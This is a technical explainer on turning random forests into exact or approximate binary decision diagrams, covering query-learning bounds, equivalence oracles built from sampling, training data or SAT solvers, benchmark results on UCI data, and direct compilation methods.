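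The two binary searches in an update take at most 2⌈log₂ *m*⌉ membership queries in total. The rest of the update compares the new node with those already found, because edges from nodes above it may need to change and its own edges may lead to nodes below it. These comparisons take at most four queries per known node, so they add fewer than 4*n*. Multiplying the maximum number of queries per update by *n* gives the bound.

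For the three-tree forest, the bound is 2 × 6 × (2 + 12) = 168 queries, far more than the eight needed to write out the whole table. The method saves queries when there are many conditions and few nodes. With 40 conditions and a diagram of 100 nodes, the bound is 41,200 queries, while the table has more than a trillion rows. If a diagram for those 40 conditions had more than about 524,000 nodes, the bound would again exceed the number of rows.

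The number of variables has little effect on the query bound, which grows with its logarithm. Doubling the number of variables adds only 2*n* queries to the bound, whereas doubling the number of nodes roughly quadruples it. But more variables also make each query string longer. Nakamura puts the learner's running time at up to about *m* times the number of membership queries, which is a large factor for a forest with thousands of conditions.

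The 1997 algorithm for two classes had a bound of 2*n*(⌈log₂ *m*⌉ + 3*n*). The improvement in the leading term from 6*n*² to 4*n*² comes from a more detailed count. *An efficient query learning algorithm for zero-suppressed binary decision diagrams* (Mizumoto, Todoroki and colleagues, 2017) adapts the method to a kind of diagram that represents families of sets. Its bound of *n*(⌊log *m*⌋ + 4*n*) membership queries also has the leading term 4*n*².

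Current automata learners have a similar limit on queries. *Formalized Run-Time Analysis of Active Learning* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof for L#, a learner for automata that produce an output at every step. With *n* states, two input symbols and counterexamples of length at most *m*, L# needs at most 3*n*(*n* + 1) + (*n* + 1)⌈log₂ *m*⌉ + 1 queries. This bound also grows with the square of the number of states and only with the logarithm of the counterexample length. The paper also proves that no polynomial learner exists for ordinary automata if the equivalence oracle answers only "yes" or "no", without giving counterexamples. Nakamura's method needs counterexamples too, because each update starts from one.

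### Tests on random diagrams

Nakamura tested the bounds on randomly generated diagrams. The generator chose variables for the nodes, connected each node at random to others further down, and reduced the result. It repeated this until exactly the required number of nodes remained. The figures below are averages over ten diagrams of each size, all with 3,200 variables and 32 classes.

| Nodes | Membership queries | Upper bound | Equivalence queries |
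|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4,450 | 42,400 | 69 |
| 800 | 240,000 | 2.58 million | 753 |
| 3,200 | 3.58 million | 41.0 million | 3,020 |
| 12,800 | 53.3 million | 656 million | 11,500 |
| 51,200 | 726 million | 10.5 billion | 41,000 |

The learner used between 7% and 11% of the membership queries that the bound allows. The number of queries grew nearly as fast as the bound, increasing by a factor of 3.6 to 3.9 each time the number of nodes doubled. The number of equivalence queries was closer to its limit, at 94% of the number of nodes for the diagrams with 3,200 nodes and 80% for the largest. Most counterexamples in these tests therefore revealed only one node.

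The number of variables hardly affected the number of membership queries. When Nakamura held the size at 3,200 nodes and raised the number of variables from 100 to 51,200, the average stayed between 3.58 and 3.87 million queries. This fits the formula, in which the 512-fold increase adds at most nine to the logarithm, while the nodes contribute a term of 6,400.

The number of classes affected the number of membership queries mainly when there were few classes. With 3,200 nodes and 3,200 variables, diagrams with two classes took 1.40 million queries and diagrams with four took 2.37 million. From 32 classes to 512, the count rose only from 3.58 to 3.71 million. Nakamura suggests that fewer classes allow fewer distinct functions, which may make the target easier to identify.

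These tests measure the learner under favourable conditions, because the target is a reduced diagram. A program can compare the target with a hypothesis node by node, and any difference leads to a counterexample. When the target is a forest, the program has no second diagram to compare with the hypothesis.

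## Who answers the equivalence query, and when the result is exact

Nakamura's theorem assumes an oracle that answers every equivalence query correctly. The forest can answer only membership queries, so another procedure has to compare the forest with the diagram.

The learner can check a counterexample by running the forest on it once, but a "yes" comes with no evidence it can check. The main danger is therefore a wrong "yes", which makes the learner stop with a diagram that still differs from the forest.

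An unfinished diagram still gives a lower bound on the size of the exact one. Each genuine counterexample adds a node of the target, so the learner's diagram never has more nodes than the reduced diagram that matches the forest on every assignment. In Nakamura's experiments, the diagrams for the breast cancer forests had 242 nodes on average when the learner stopped, so the full reduced diagrams have at least that many on average.

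### Random sampling

The simplest oracle draws inputs at random and runs both the forest and the diagram on each. If their outputs differ on an input, the oracle returns that input as a counterexample. If their outputs agree on the whole sample, it answers "yes".

Angluin (1988) gives the sample size that this requires. Let ε be the highest acceptable probability that the final diagram and the forest disagree on a random input, and let δ be the acceptable risk of ending with a worse diagram than that. For the *i*-th equivalence query, the oracle draws

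$$q_i = \frac{1}{\varepsilon}\left(\ln\frac{1}{\delta} + i\ln 2\right)$$

inputs, rounded up. To see why this is enough, suppose that the *i*-th hypothesis is wrong on at least a share ε of inputs. One random input fails to reveal this with probability at most 1 − ε, and *q*ᵢ independent inputs all fail with probability at most (1 − ε)^*q*ᵢ, which is no more than e^(−ε*q*ᵢ). With the formula for *q*ᵢ, that equals δ/2^*i*. The risks over successive queries are then at most δ/2, δ/4, δ/8 and so on, which add up to less than δ however many queries the learner makes.

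With ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, the first query takes 369 inputs and the 242nd takes about 17,100. If all 242 tests ran to their full length, they would take about 2.1 million runs of the forest, about nine times the 239,000 membership queries that Nakamura's bound allows for 242 nodes and 594 variables. The actual number of runs would be lower, since a test ends at the first disagreement. Greater accuracy requires many more inputs than greater confidence, because dividing ε by 100 multiplies every sample by 100, while dividing δ by 100 adds only about 460 inputs to each test.

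Because the forest classifies the inputs, a program can generate them without labels. But the guarantee covers only the distribution they are drawn from. Random strings of bits would be a poor choice for the breast cancer forests, because fewer than one assignment in 10^139 can occur, so almost every test would use an impossible one. Drawing each feature separately from its range avoids this, but it produces combinations of measurements that no tumour has. Real examples would be best, but the data set has only 569, and the argument needs fresh inputs for each query. The first two queries alone would take 369 and 439, a total of 808.

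Even with a good distribution, the diagram can be wrong on rare inputs. Suppose one in 1,000 inputs to the three-tree forest has 3 ≤ x < 5 and y ≥ 3, and the learner has reached its fourth hypothesis, "class 1 if a and c both hold". Among real inputs, this rule is wrong on exactly that group. The fourth test draws 577 inputs and has a 56% chance of missing the whole group. The learner would then stop with a diagram that gives x = 4, y = 7 the wrong class. This doesn't violate the guarantee, because the error rate of 0.1% is below the 1% allowed.

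Such errors hardly affect the diagram's average accuracy, but they can matter when the diagram is used to check whether a statement holds for every input. A single exception makes "no input with x below 3 gets class 0" false, and an approximately correct diagram may lack an exception that the forest contains.

### Agreement with the training data

For real forests, Nakamura uses the training data as the oracle. A program compares the hypothesis with the training examples and returns any example that the hypothesis misclassifies. If there is none, the program returns "yes" and the learner stops.

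The program uses only the examples that the forest classifies correctly. Their labels in the data match the forest's output, so every counterexample is genuine. A misclassified example would mislead the learner because its label would contradict the reply to a membership query. The program could have kept such examples by relabelling them with the forest's output. Because it drops them, it never checks whether the diagram reproduces the forest's known mistakes, as an exact copy must.

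The three-tree forest shows how early the learner can stop. Suppose the four training examples have x equal to 2 or 6 and y equal to 1 or 7, and the conditions are left unmerged. The forest assigns class 1 to both examples with x = 2 and class 0 to both with x = 6, and we assume these classes are correct. The first two counterexamples can be 111 and 010, as before. The learner then has the rule "class 1 if c holds", which fits all four examples, so it stops with three of the six nodes. Its diagram assigns class 1 to the point x = 4, y = 1, but the forest assigns it class 0. The training data cannot reveal this error because no example has x between 3 and 5.

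On real data sets, the oracle leaves much more of the input space unchecked. The merged iris forests have about 44 conditions on four features, which divide the possible inputs into at most about 20,000 cells. The forest gives the same class to every input in a cell. Nakamura trains each forest on four fifths of the 150 examples, so the oracle checks at most 120 cells. For the breast cancer forests, it checks at most about 455 cells, out of a total that may approach 10^40.

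Agreement with the training data also gives no error rate for new inputs. Angluin's argument needs a fresh random sample for each hypothesis, but here the learner corrects the diagram on the same examples until it fits them. The diagrams that Nakamura learned this way were less accurate on test data than the forests for seven of the ten data sets, so those diagrams were not exact copies. A small diagram from this procedure is weak evidence that the forest's rule is simple, since the learner may have stopped before it found the complicated parts.

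### A solver as the oracle

An exact answer has to cover every cell. When there are few features, a program can run the forest and the diagram on one input from each cell. The merged iris forests have 20,000 cells, and the original 104 conditions can create roughly 530,000. Nakamura's blood donation data also have four features, and the 322 original conditions give at most about 44 million cells. For these two data sets, a program could have answered every equivalence query exactly by testing every cell. With 30 features, this is no longer possible.

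A SAT solver can cover all the cells without listing them. It takes a logical formula and either finds an assignment that makes it true or proves that none exists. For an equivalence query, the formula is true when the forest and the diagram give an input different classes. An assignment that makes it true is therefore a counterexample, and a proof that none exists is a reliable "yes".

Ji and Darwiche describe the usual way to write a forest as a formula, with one auxiliary variable for each tree's vote. In the three-tree forest, let v₁, v₂ and v₃ stand for votes for class 1. The formula makes v₁ true exactly when a is true, v₂ exactly when b is false, and v₃ exactly when c is true. The forest gives class 1 when v₁ + v₂ + v₃ ≥ 2. To test the hypothesis "class 1 if a and c both hold", the program uses a solver to look for an assignment with at least two votes for class 1 on which a and c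 do not both hold. The solver can return 001 or 100. The program must also check for the opposite disagreement, where the forest gives class 0 and the diagram gives class 1, but here there is none.

Adding the constraint that if a holds, then c holds excludes the impossible assignment 100. Choi and colleagues use a constraint of this kind with their prefix encoding. A feature with *k* thresholds needs *k* − 1 such implications, so the 594 merged conditions in the breast cancer forests need fewer than 594 implications in total.

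With the implications in place, a "yes" proves that the diagram is exact on every real input, but not necessarily on every assignment. On the three-tree forest, the solver would accept the fifth hypothesis, which has five nodes and is wrong only on the impossible assignment 100. Nakamura's limits on the number of queries still apply, because every counterexample reveals a node of the target. But the accepted diagram may not be the unique reduced one, and it may depend on which counterexamples the solver returns. Membership queries can still contain impossible assignments, so the program has to run the trees on yes/no variables instead of numbers.

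Other solvers can also answer the query. An SMT solver works with the numerical conditions directly, so it needs no implications. An integer programming solver represents the votes as sums, which suits forests that average class probabilities. Nakamura's forests come from scikit-learn, which averages them, so a solver given a formula that only counts votes could prove the diagram equal to the wrong function. The formula must also break ties the way scikit-learn does.

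The program also has to translate the diagram. SAT solvers usually take a list of clauses, each of which requires at least one of several conditions to hold. *Precise Quantitative Analysis of Binarized Neural Networks* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) converts a diagram with 2,994 nodes into 140,753 clauses that use only its input variables. With an auxiliary variable for each node, the number of clauses grows only in proportion to the number of nodes.

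Only the diagram's part of the formula changes between queries, so an incremental solver can reuse some of its earlier work. One such solver, *Dsat* (2026), also accepts variables with many values, so a single variable can represent all the intervals of a feature and the implications become unnecessary. Its test on forests converts 29 formulas from forests with trees of depth four into clauses, but does not compare a forest with a diagram.

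### Why the check is hard in the worst case

No solver can be fast on every forest unless satisfiability can also be solved fast. The 200-line admissions checklist shows why. Each line requires at least one of three things to be true, so an applicant fails if all three are false on any line. "Fails" is therefore an OR of 200 conjunctions, which a forest can express.

Each line becomes a tree that tests the three things in turn and votes for class 1, "fails", if all three are false, and for class 0 otherwise. Another 199 trees have no tests and always vote for class 1. The forest has 399 trees, so a majority is 200. An applicant who fails at least one line gets at least 200 votes for class 1, while an applicant who satisfies every line gets exactly 199 and is put in class 0. In general, an OR of *k* conjunctions becomes a forest of *k* small trees plus *k* − 1 constant ones.

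An equivalence query can compare this forest with the diagram that consists of a single sink for class 1. If they are equal, nobody can pass the checklist; otherwise, the counterexample is an applicant who can. One equivalence query therefore solves the satisfiability problem. Nakamura's learner would face this hard problem at its second query, because its first two hypotheses are constant diagrams.

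The equivalence check is coNP-complete. A counterexample is a short proof of a "no", but nobody knows a short proof for every "yes". In *On Tractable Representations of Binary Neural Networks*, Shi, Shih and colleagues (2020) start from the same question, whether an OR of conjunctions is always true, to prove that checking robustness is coNP-complete. They add a new condition to the OR as a further alternative. The enlarged rule is true whenever the new condition holds, and it is always true only if the original OR is. An input's class is then unable to change if and only if the original OR is always true, so a fast test of robustness would answer the original question.

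The difficulty comes from the number of trees in the checklist forest. The trees are tiny, and the conditions can be independent of each other, so neither deep trees nor impossible assignments are the cause. With three trees of ten leaves each, a program can try all 1,000 combinations of leaves, and trying every combination takes polynomial time for any fixed number of trees. Diagrams are harder to combine than trees. *Explaining Decisions in ML Models* (2024) shows that an ensemble of just two ordered diagrams can express any satisfiability problem if they test the variables in different orders.

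Equivalence queries may still be feasible for some real forests, even though they are hard in the worst case. Ji and Darwiche report that, of the methods for explaining a forest's decisions, those that use solvers can handle the most trees. These methods also search a forest's structure for an input with a different class, but they don't have to include a learned diagram in the formula or repeat the search each time the diagram grows.

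### Measured results on neural networks

The closest precedent is a method that Shih, Darwiche and Choi published in 2019 for binarized neural networks, in which the weights and the signals between neurons take only two values. The method uses Nakamura's learner for diagrams with two sinks. A program answers each equivalence query by turning the network and the diagram into formulas and giving them to a SAT solver.

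Zhang and colleagues compare this method with their own, which builds the diagram directly from the structure of the network. The test network has five hidden neurons and 64 inputs, one for each pixel of a black-and-white image. It distinguishes the handwritten digits 0 and 8 with 94% accuracy. Each diagram covers only the images that differ from a starting image by at most a set number of pixels. The starting images are a 0, an 8 and a smiling face.

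| Starting image | Pixels that may change | Nodes in learned diagram | Time with learner and solver | Time with direct method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digit 0 | 5 | 1 | 1.7 seconds | under 0.01 seconds |
| Digit 0 | 7 | 2,202 | 37 minutes | 0.01 seconds |
| Digit 8 | 7 | 2,431 | 54 minutes | 0.03 seconds |
| Smile | 3 | 1,437 | 7 minutes | 0.02 seconds |
| Smile | 4 | 6,048 | 58 minutes | 0.04 seconds |
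| Smile | 5 | 12,297 | 7.1 hours | 0.09 seconds |
| Smile | 6 | not finished | over 8 hours | 0.25 seconds |

The method works well when the answer is simple. The single node in the first row means no change of up to five pixels alters that image's class, and the solver helped prove this in under two seconds. The smile takes much longer, and Zhang and colleagues suggest this may be because it is so unlike a real 0.

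For the smile, going from four pixels to five doubled the number of nodes and multiplied the time by more than seven. The bound on membership queries grows roughly with the square of the number of nodes, so doubling the nodes would account for about a fourfold increase in time. The rest may come from the equivalence queries, since there are more of them and each formula contains a larger diagram. Zhang and colleagues attribute the method's limits to the difficulty of SAT solving, and in 2021 their paper *BDD4BNN* already described the networks the method could handle as "toy BNNs".

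The regions are small too. Of the roughly 1.8 × 10^19 possible 64-pixel images, only about 8.3 million differ from the smile in at most five pixels, so a program could have run this tiny network on each one. The results show that a solver can serve as the oracle, but they include no example where this was the only practical way to get an exact diagram.

No published experiment appears to have used a solver in this way to learn the diagram of a forest, so there are no running times to compare with those for neural networks. *A canonical generalization of OBDD* (2026) presents a learner for a broader class of diagrams, but that learner also relies on equivalence queries.

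*Approximate Optimal Active Learning of Decision Trees* (2025) avoids equivalence queries by fixing the set of possible hypotheses in advance. In its worked example, the target is a full tree of depth two on three yes/no features. Each of the three tests can use any of the three features, and each of the four leaves can have either of two classes, so there are 432 candidate trees. After each membership query, a solver-based counter estimates how many candidates still fit the answers. The method can identify the target only if it is among the candidates, and for a forest, nobody knows in advance how large a diagram to allow.

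For forests, a program could also combine the three oracles by looking for counterexamples first in the training data, then in random samples, and calling the solver only when both fail to find one. This would avoid many slow searches, because most equivalence queries in a long run find that the diagram and the forest still differ, and any genuine counterexample is enough to show that. Only the last query needs a proof that no counterexample exists. If the solver runs out of time on that query, the diagram may still be exact, but its exactness will be unproven.

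## What the learned diagrams looked like on benchmark data

Nakamura tried the learner on 12 data sets from the UCI Machine Learning Repository, a public collection that researchers use to compare classifiers. All the features are numeric. The smallest data set contains four measurements for each of 150 iris flowers, and the largest contains 19,020 events from a gamma-ray telescope. For each data set, Nakamura used scikit-learn to grow a single decision tree and a forest of 100 trees with the default settings, which do not limit tree depth.

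The experiment used five-fold cross-validation, which splits the data into five parts and measures accuracy on each part after training on the other four. The figures below are averages over the five runs. In every run, the learner worked on merged conditions and used the training data as its oracle.

### Counting the nodes

A tree has a leaf at the end of every path, while a reduced diagram has only one sink per class. A tree of yes/no tests always has one more leaf than it has tests, so a diagram could look half the size of a tree while containing the same tests. To make the comparison fair, Nakamura counts all of a tree's leaves with the same class as one node. This cuts the average tree for the breast cancer data from 37.4 nodes to 20.2 (18.2 tests and two classes).

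Each tree in a forest keeps its own class nodes because it contributes its own result to the final decision. Counted this way, the iris forests have 965 nodes, of which 665 are tests and 300 are class nodes. All node counts for trees and forests below follow the same rule.

### Single trees

For the iris, Parkinson's disease and gene expression data, the diagrams have exactly as many nodes as the trees, averaging 9.8, 14.2 and 11.8 respectively. These trees are so small that all the paths in each tree are consistent with a single variable order, so merging identical leaves is enough to make the tree an ordered diagram.

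Nakamura writes that the learner recovers these trees exactly, and the node counts support this. The learner's diagram cannot have more nodes than the target's reduced diagram, which cannot have more nodes than the tree. Since the learner's diagram and the tree have the same number of nodes, the learner found every node. The conversion is therefore exact for the tree with merged conditions, even though the oracle checked only training examples.

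The breast cancer diagrams average 20.0 nodes and the trees 20.2, a difference of one node in one of the five runs. In the run that Nakamura illustrates, the tree tests whether feature 10 is at most 1.0476, and one of the two answers leads straight to class 0. This test separated the classes well when the tree-growing program chose it, but the tests that the program later added on the other branch would also have put the training examples with that answer in class 0. The learned diagram omits the test on feature 10 and still fits the training data.

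The test is redundant only for the training data. If an input continues past it and ends in class 1, moving feature 10 to the other side of the threshold changes the tree's output to class 0. The diagram still gives class 1, because the tree tests feature 10 nowhere else and the diagram doesn't test it at all. The two are different classifiers, although trees and diagrams have the same average test accuracy of 0.924.

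McTavish, Seltzer and colleagues (2026), in *Compressing Collections of Trees with Decision Equivalence*, replace each tree in a collection with the smallest equivalent tree within a depth limit, which leaves the class of every input unchanged. This removes more than 15% of the leaves from many ensembles of shallow trees trained with AdaBoost, which gives the trees weighted votes. The trees remain separate, so the method does not produce a single graph of the ensemble's rule.

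On the musk data, which concern the smell of molecules, the diagrams have 123 nodes, compared with 128 for the trees. Accuracy fell from 0.965 to 0.964, so at least a few predictions changed.

For the other seven data sets, the diagrams are larger than the trees. The increase is small for robot navigation, from 32.7 nodes to 45.6, but much larger for waveform, from 401 to 3,810. The largest is for the epileptic seizure data, from 1,850 nodes to 410,000, a factor of 222. A large tree can test the same conditions in different orders on different branches, but a diagram must use one order throughout. On some branches, the diagram must therefore test a condition earlier than the tree does and keep the two answers on separate paths until the difference matters.

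Accuracy changed by less than 0.01 on six of these seven data sets. On the epileptic seizure data, it fell from 0.472 to 0.456, or about 180 fewer correct predictions out of 11,500. Nakamura suggests that this tree's rule is complex for the chosen variable order, so a diagram that fits the data may approximate the rule poorly.

### Forests

The epileptic seizure and telescope forests were too large for the learner, which left ten data sets.

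| Data set | Forest nodes | Diagram nodes | Single-tree accuracy | Forest accuracy | Diagram accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iris | 965 | 19.4 | 0.947 | 0.947 | 0.947 |
| Parkinson's disease | 1,480 | 175 | 0.856 | 0.892 | 0.892 |
| Breast cancer | 1,940 | 242 | 0.924 | 0.961 | 0.944 |
| Blood donation | 11,800 | 1,540 | 0.713 | 0.749 | 0.738 |
| Robot navigation | 12,900 | 746 | 0.995 | 0.995 | 0.996 |
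| Gene expression | 2,430 | 2,480 | 0.974 | 0.996 | 0.903 |
| Wine quality (red) | 29,000 | 168,000 | 0.650 | 0.692 | 0.610 |
| Wine quality (white) | 91,600 | 1,150,000 | 0.604 | 0.679 | 0.608 |
| Musk | 17,500 | 563,000 | 0.965 | 0.975 | 0.906 |
| Waveform | 42,200 | 1,760,000 | 0.735 | 0.854 | 0.703 |

In the first five rows, the diagrams are roughly 8 to 50 times smaller than the forests and lose at most 0.017 in accuracy. The iris and robot results are less useful than they look, because a single tree is about as accurate as the diagram and much smaller, with 9.8 and 32.7 nodes respectively. Someone who wanted a compact classifier for the robot data would have no reason to grow a forest of 12,900 nodes and convert it into a diagram of 746.

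The method looks better on the Parkinson's disease, breast cancer and blood donation data, where the diagrams are more accurate than single trees and much smaller than the forests. They still have roughly ten times as many nodes as the single trees, and their accuracy gains over those trees are modest in absolute terms, at about 7 more correct answers out of 195 for Parkinson's disease, 11 out of 569 for breast cancer and 19 out of 748 for blood donation.

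The diagrams in the last five rows are larger than the forests and clearly less accurate. They range from 2% larger for gene expression to almost 42 times larger for waveform. In four of the five cases, the diagram is also less accurate than a single tree. For example, the waveform diagrams have 1.76 million nodes and an accuracy of 0.703, compared with 0.735 for single trees of 401 nodes.

Nakamura gives the same explanation as for the epileptic seizure tree, which is plausible given how the learner works. A tree-growing program chooses tests that separate the classes for many examples at once. The query learner adds each node in response to a single counterexample, and nothing in its procedure favours unfinished diagrams that do well on new inputs.

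Each waveform run had 4,000 training examples, and the learner needed a counterexample from among them to add each node. To reach 1.76 million nodes, it must have used each example more than 400 times on average. An example can be reused because an update doesn't always correct the counterexample that prompted it and can also change how the diagram classifies other examples.

### How far the diagrams differ from the forests

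Nakamura reports how accurate the forests and diagrams are, but not how often they agree with each other. Their accuracies still imply a minimum rate of disagreement, because two classifiers that give an example the same class are either both right or both wrong. On the waveform data, the accuracies differ by 0.151, so the forests and diagrams must disagree on at least 15% of the test examples, or about 750 of the 5,000.

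Merging the conditions slightly improved the waveform forests in Nakamura and Sakurada's tests, so this gap must have arisen later, when the learner stopped with an unfinished diagram.

The share of test examples on which the forest and the diagram disagree also has an upper limit. At least one of them is wrong whenever they disagree, so the share cannot exceed the sum of their error rates. For the waveform data, that sum is 14.6% + 29.7% = 44.3%. The lower and upper limits are much closer together for the gene expression data, at 9.3% and 10.1%. On the robot data, the forest and the diagram disagree on less than 1% of the examples, so the diagram is a good substitute for the forest on inputs like those in the data set. The range for the blood donation data, 1.1% to 51.3%, is too wide to be informative.

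Two classifiers with the same accuracy can still make different mistakes, so equal scores don't show that they are identical. The Parkinson's disease forests and diagrams both score 0.892, but they could disagree on up to 21.6% of the test examples.

An earlier version of the experiment gives more evidence that the diagrams are incomplete. In a preprint from March 2023, Nakamura used a slightly different learner on forests with the same sizes, accuracies and numbers of conditions. The iris diagrams averaged 18.2 nodes, compared with 19.4 in the later version, the robot diagrams 1,010 compared with 746, and the gene expression diagrams 3,540 compared with 2,480. Both versions describe the same rule for ordering the variables. A forest has only one reduced diagram for a given order, so if the forests and variable orders were the same, exact diagrams would have had the same sizes in both versions.

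The iris diagrams from both versions match the forests' accuracy of 0.947, but on that assumption at least one version's diagrams cannot all be exact. Exact gene expression diagrams must have at least 3,540 nodes on average, so the later version's diagrams are more than 1,000 nodes too small on average. By contrast, the diagrams learned from single trees for iris, Parkinson's disease and gene expression are the same size in both versions, as exact copies should be.

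Results from compilation suggest the same. Ji and Darwiche list an exact diagram with 1,802 nodes for another iris forest of 100 trees with depth at most four. That is far more than 19.4, though the comparison is only rough because the forests and variable orders differ.

The experiment does not establish that any forest was converted exactly, and the accuracy gaps rule out exact conversion for most of them. Nakamura concludes only that the method produced compact, accurate diagrams for some data sets and large, inaccurate ones for others. A compact, accurate diagram is enough for one use Nakamura has in mind, running a classifier on hardware with limited resources.

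### Later experiments

No experiment from 2025 or 2026 appears to have repeated these conversions with an oracle that checks every input. Hokkaido University's list of Nakamura's publications includes a December 2025 paper with Naoki Marui and Kento Sakurada, but it is about merging conditions.

Exact recovery of forests has succeeded with a more informative kind of query. In *From Counterfactuals to Trees*, Khouna, Ferry and Vidal (2025) rebuilt random forests as equivalent single trees using queries that return counterfactuals, which are changed versions of an input that receive a different class. Each counterfactual therefore gives information about where the class changes. For some tests, they also measured agreement between the original and the copy on 3,000 inputs drawn uniformly from the whole input space, which can expose differences that a test set would miss.

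*Clustering-Based Artificial Tree Ensembles for Random Forest Approximation* (2026) also reports deviation from the forest separately from test error. Its method groups the trees and replaces them with a smaller set of artificial ones. Grouping the trees at random generally leads to larger deviations from the forest, but the differences in test error are less pronounced, so test error alone would have hidden much of the difference between the approximations.

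If the aim is only a small, accurate diagram, a program can learn one from labelled data without growing a forest first. *Learning Minimum-Size BDDs* (Komusiewicz, Schidler and colleagues, 2025) studies how to find the smallest diagram that fits a set of labelled examples, which is an NP-complete problem. Van Dijk's thesis at Delft University of Technology (2025) instead uses local search, which improves a diagram through a series of small changes. Comparing query learning with these methods on the same data would show how much the forest's answers to membership queries add to the training labels.

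## Building the exact diagram directly from the trees

Nakamura's procedure already uses the trees to choose and order the yes/no variables. A program with access to the trees can instead combine them directly, without queries, which is called compilation. Every step preserves the class of every input, so the result is exact by construction and no oracle has to confirm it. The difficulty is that a compiler may have to build structures far larger than the forest, and sometimes far larger than the final diagram.

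### Adding up the votes

Gossen and Steffen first convert each tree into an ordered diagram. All the diagrams must follow the same variable order, so a program rebuilds each tree to fit it. The program finds which of the tree's conditions comes first in the order, works out what remains of the tree after a "yes" and after a "no", and repeats the process on both remainders. It then replaces the class at each sink with a list of numbers, one per class. In a forest with classes A, B and C, a vote for B becomes (0, 1, 0).

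The program can now add the diagrams. To add two, it walks down both at once from their roots. At each step it picks whichever of the two current conditions comes earlier in the order and follows both answers. When it reaches a sink in both diagrams, it adds the two lists and makes the sum a new sink. It stores the result for each pair of nodes, so the work for one addition grows at most with the product of the two diagrams' sizes. Once it has added the last tree's diagram, every sink holds a complete vote count. The program then replaces each count with the winning class and reduces the diagram again.

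The three-tree forest has only two classes, so the program only needs to count the votes for class 1. The sum of the trees for a and b has six nodes: one for a, two for b, and sinks for 0, 1 and 2 votes. Adding the tree for c gives ten nodes, three of which test c. The program then turns 0 and 1 votes into class 0, and 2 and 3 votes into class 1. Two of the tests of c now lead to the same class either way, so the program removes them, which leaves the familiar six-node diagram. If the program also removes impossible paths, the vote diagram has nine nodes and the final one has five.

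The program has to compute the majority last because the majorities of two groups of trees do not determine the majority of all the trees. Suppose three trees vote 2 to 1 for class 1 and three others vote 3 to 0 for class 0. Class 0 then wins by 4 to 2. If the first group instead votes 3 to 0 for class 1 and the second votes 2 to 1 for class 0, each group has the same majority as before, but class 1 wins by 4 to 2. Since the group majorities are the same in both cases, the program has to keep the vote counts until the end, along with all the nodes that separate one count from another.

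*Forest GUMP* (Murtovi, Bainczyk and colleagues, 2023) presents a tool that carries out these steps and displays the diagrams. Its example is an iris forest of three trees with 39 nodes. The vote diagram has 83 nodes. Removing the impossible paths reduces it to 43, and taking the majority reduces it to 18.

Gossen and Steffen use another three-tree iris forest to show how the level of detail affects the diagram's size. A diagram that records which tree cast which vote has 108 nodes. One that records only the counts has 79, and one that records only the winner has 64, which drops to 50 when impossible paths are removed. Fifteen nodes are enough to separate *Iris setosa* from the other two species. The gap between recording votes and recording counts widens quickly as trees are added. With a hundred trees and three classes, there are 3^100 possible sequences of votes but only 5,151 possible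 combinations of counts.

With path removal at every stage, Gossen and Steffen compiled forests of up to 10,000 trees, and the diagrams grew far less than the forests. For the iris data, the final diagram had 722 nodes with 100 trees, 1,458 with 1,000 and 1,267 with 10,000. A tic-tac-toe forest of 5.67 million nodes became a diagram of 1,529 nodes. Classifying a flower took about 44,000 steps on average with the largest iris forest, compared with seven in its diagram.

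Sizes can level off like this because later trees mostly repeat conditions from earlier ones, and the vote shares stabilize as trees are added. For tic-tac-toe, the limited number of possible inputs also helps. The board has nine squares with three possible states each, so there are at most 19,683 inputs, however many trees vote.

For forests that average class probabilities, such as Nakamura's, a compiler would have to add the probabilities instead of votes. Gossen and Steffen consider this easy to implement, but they expect so many different sums that an approximation may be necessary.

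### Results on shallow forests

Later work from Steffen's group at TU Dortmund used a broader benchmark of 19 forests with 15 to 100 trees, none deeper than four tests. The table shows some of its results for the vote-adding method. The forest sizes here include every leaf, unlike Nakamura's counts.

| Data set | Trees | Conditions | Forest nodes | Diagram nodes | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
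| threeOf9 | 100 | 9 | 1,364 | 3 | 0.12 seconds |
| Iris | 100 | 94 | 1,200 | 1,802 | 2.6 seconds |
| Ring | 25 | 287 | 625 | 190,706 | 2.5 minutes |
| Appendicitis | 50 | 207 | 722 | 1,118,961 | 7.4 minutes |
| Waveform-21 | 15 | 214 | 465 | 3,382,041 | 9.9 minutes |
| Segmentation | 15 | 148 | 329 | 9,216,490 | 27 minutes |
| Twonorm | 15 | 225 | 465 | 9,286,188 | 37 minutes |

Forest size is a poor guide to diagram size. The segmentation forest is the smallest in the table, yet its diagram has 28,000 times as many nodes. The threeOf9 forest is the largest, but it has only nine conditions, so at most 512 different assignments are possible. If the count of three nodes for its diagram includes the sinks, a single test decides the vote of its 100 trees.

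The size of the final diagram also understates the memory needed to build it. *Compilation-Based Explainability of Tree Ensembles* (Murtovi, 2025) compares the complete vote diagram with the diagram left after the majority step for all 19 forests. For one forest, the vote diagram was 141 times larger. A compiler can therefore run out of memory even when the final diagram would fit easily.

One remedy is to stop counting once the result is certain. If class A leads by 20 votes and only 15 trees remain, the program can record class A and discard the exact count. This made the vote-adding method 3.62 times faster on average without changing any prediction. It cannot help until about half the trees have voted, and by then the diagram may already be very large. A variant that guesses the winner earlier can change the class of some inputs, so its diagram is no longer exact.

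### Unrolling the forest into one graph

Vote adding processes one tree at a time, for all inputs at once. The program described by Murtovi, Schlüter and Steffen (2025) in *An Efficient Compilation-Based Approach to Explaining Random Forests Through Decision Trees* instead follows one path through all the trees before starting another path. It copies the tests of the first tree, and at each leaf it records the vote and continues from the root of the next tree. At a leaf of the last tree, it writes down the class with the most votes, then goes back and takes the next branch.

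Without shortcuts, this produces *m*^*n* leaves for *n* trees with *m* leaves each. Fifteen trees with 16 leaves each would give more than 10^18. To avoid most of them, the program records the range still open for each feature and skips any test whose answer follows from it. It also stops a path when the remaining votes cannot change the winner. It stores every finished part of the graph in a table and links to the stored part instead of building an identical one.

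In the three-tree forest, class 1 gets one vote if a holds. If b then fails, class 1 gets a second vote and wins. If b holds, the vote is tied, but x is below 3, so c must hold and class 1 still wins. Both answers to b lead to the same class, so the program drops that test. If a fails and b holds, class 0 has two votes and wins. If both fail, the class depends on c. The resulting diagram has five nodes, as does the vote-adding result once its impossible paths are removed.

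The result is a decision diagram in the sense used here because its branches merge, although Murtovi and colleagues call it a decision tree. It is unordered, meaning that different paths can test the conditions in different orders. Bryant's uniqueness theorem therefore does not apply, and two parts that represent the same rule may look different and fail to merge.

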